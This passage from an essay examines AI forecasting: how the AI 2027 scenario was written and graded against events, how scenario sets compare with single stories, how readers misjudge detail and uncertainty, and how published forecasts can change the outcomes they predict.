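Writing the story also exposed a problem that a growth model would not have shown. Lifland and his co-authors tried to write a happy ending in which the world takes as long as it needs to make AI safe, but they could not find a believable way for the United States and China to reach that outcome. The happy ending they published relies on a short pause being enough. Lifland said they included a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look too confident.

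A story also has to be specific about things nobody can predict. Lifland put the chance that AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Choosing the likeliest event at every step does not solve this. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome would leave it out every time, yet over three years the chance of at least one such event is

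1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 0.67

so the resulting story would be calmer than most real futures. He thought the team should probably have included more surprises, although critics would then have picked on them.

### The year in the title

AI 2027 attracted more attention than its authors expected, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended it. But many readers fixed on the year 2027, which Lifland blames partly on the title. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, which is different from their median, the year by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

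Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers confused the median with the most likely year. When the team released a new model, several articles compared its median with the old most likely year and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The articles also attributed to Kokotajlo dates that the team's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions, although a note on the page identified the assumptions as Lifland's. The team has since made Kokotajlo's values the default. Anyone who publishes an interactive model should expect people to treat the default result as the forecast, even if a note beside it explains otherwise.

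By April 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier instead of later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The authors had also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, hoping for a wider debate, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. The most useful criticism came from two outside critics, who found technical faults in the model of AI timelines published with the story. The team corrected the model. One graph the authors had shared did not match it.

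### Scoring the story

Because *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, its authors can check it against events. They mainly measure how fast events move compared with the story. In the story, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the story's pace. The table shows how the authors judged some other predictions.

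| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| AI automates much programming work in early 2026 | Largely correct |
| China starts to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
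| China's best models are about six months behind | At least four months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace of progress at about 65 percent of what AI 2027 predicted. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each category. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives 75 percent.

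Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70 to 90 percent. Readers cannot tell how much of the increase reflects faster progress, because the update dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been much slower than in the story. The update is open about this change, but an estimate from an outside group using a fixed list of predictions would be more convincing.

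For anyone interested in AI's effects on society, the pattern of errors matters more than the average error. AI 2027 was fairly accurate on programming and revenue but less accurate on politics and public opinion. Its authors say their biggest error was predicting how prominent AI would be in people's minds. The chapter on late 2026 predicts that AI will take some jobs and create others, and that the market for junior programmers will be in turmoil. This roughly fits the evidence of weak employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI, though the prediction is vague enough to fit many outcomes. The authors warned from the start that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026, so its accuracy so far is little evidence for either of its two endings.

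### Several scenarios instead of one

Forecasters can present a set of scenarios to avoid tying the whole forecast to a single date. *The future of AI*, a study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one developer or many control the most advanced AI. Each begins with a list of assumptions, so readers can see what would have to be true for it to happen.

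In the scenario called Plateau, companies run short of good training data and AI agents remain unreliable at long tasks. A leading company tries one last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and cheap, modest AI tools gradually spread through daily life. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

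The timing in the Plateau scenario is already wrong, because progress in it stalls by late 2026. A reader can discard that scenario and keep the other four, whereas an error in *AI 2027* counts against its only story. A government can also test a plan against all ten endings and look for policies that work in most of them.

A set of scenarios can look complete when it is not. The Centre chose its scenarios partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so its ten endings do not each have a 10 percent chance. The Centre also maintains that no business-as-usual future exists, but the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues is close to one.

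### How readers take in detail and uncertainty

Every detail makes a story less probable, because the chances multiply. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each leave only an 11 percent chance for the whole story. Readers tend to feel that details make a story more probable, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 article. In one of their experiments, at a conference in 1982, two groups of professional forecasters estimated the chance of an event in the following year. The first group gave an average estimate of 0.14 percent for a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second group gave an average of 0.47 percent for a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

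The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and the theft in *AI 2027* gives readers a reason for the race with China. If a cause reminds readers of a path they had overlooked, they should raise their estimate of the broad outcome, not judge the detailed version more likely than the broad one. Writers could help by stating the probability of the broad outcome next to the story.

Forecasters may avoid numbers like these because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2020, one of which ran on the BBC News website. They showed people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, some with a numerical range and some with a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain. The range reduced trust only slightly, while the verbal warning reduced it more. These figures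 were estimates of current facts, and people may react differently to the much wider ranges in forecasts for 2030.

Words for probability are also imprecise. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent, but in a 2009 study David Budescu and colleagues found that readers typically took it to mean a much lower probability, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. Headlines about AI usually say "could", which can mean any probability from 1 to 99 percent.

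Even a forecast that readers understand may not change what they want governments to do. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of US adults that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people somewhat more worried about jobs but had little effect on their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. Respondents read only a short text, so the experiment does not show how a long, vivid story would affect them.

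### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can change the outcome it predicts, because employers, students, investors and governments can all react to it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies began to plan around it, since any company that fell behind would lose to competitors.

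In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for such reactions. In a simple version,

outcome = outcome if nobody published a forecast + r × published forecast

where r measures how strongly people react. Suppose 10 percent of junior programming jobs would disappear by 2030 without any forecast. If r is 0.5, because employers who read the forecast stop hiring early, publishing "10 percent" leads to a loss of 15 percent. The forecast that comes true is 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 percent. If r is −0.5, because the government responds by subsidising junior jobs, publishing "10 percent" leads to a loss of 5 percent, and the forecast that comes true is 6.7 percent.

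Nobody has measured r for AI, and different groups can push it in opposite directions. Employers who expect AI to do junior work may cut hiring before AI is able to do it, and the fall in youth employment would then seem to confirm the forecast. Students may instead make a forecast less accurate by avoiding the jobs it says are at risk. In a 2019 survey of Canadian medical students, Bo Gong and colleagues found that AI had put off about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice. If enough students react this way, radiologists become scarce and their pay rises, the opposite of what the students feared.

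Share prices can react to a published scenario within hours. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a firm that sells investment analysis, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as if from June 2028. In it, AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses and unemployment passes 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues leave this fall in demand out of their model. Citrini called the piece a scenario, not a prediction, but US shares fell on the next trading day, and shares in companies it had named, including DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply.

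News reports widely blamed Citrini's scenario, and the losses among the companies it named suggest that it played a part. But investors were also worried about new US tariffs and a new Anthropic announcement about updating old business software. A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that Citrini did not mention. Even a large effect on share prices would not make the forecast come true unless prices stayed low long enough to make companies cut jobs or investment.

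A forecast can also turn out wrong because people heed its warning. The AI Futures Project published a plan for avoiding disaster, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. If governments slow AI down as a result, the events of *AI 2027* will come later or not at all. Since August the project has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. A government slowdown would therefore not make the forecasts wrong, but nobody could then tell whether they had been right.

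### Who publishes the forecasts

Most of these publishers have something to gain from their forecasts. Anthropic sells AI, and forecasts of large economic effects make its product look valuable, although forecasts of mass unemployment may also invite regulation. The AI Futures Project wants governments to regulate the pace of AI development, and Citrini's customers pay for investment ideas that other people have missed. The Centre for Future Generations is particularly concerned with the European Union's dependence on foreign AI. These interests are a reason to check which assumptions produce the result that suits the publisher, though they don't make the forecasts wrong. Those assumptions are much easier to check in a published model than in a story.

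Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is difficult in practice, even for RAND. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' own RAND report, though human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text. Independent economists also depend on AI companies for data. For example, only Anthropic can decide who sees its records of how people use Claude.
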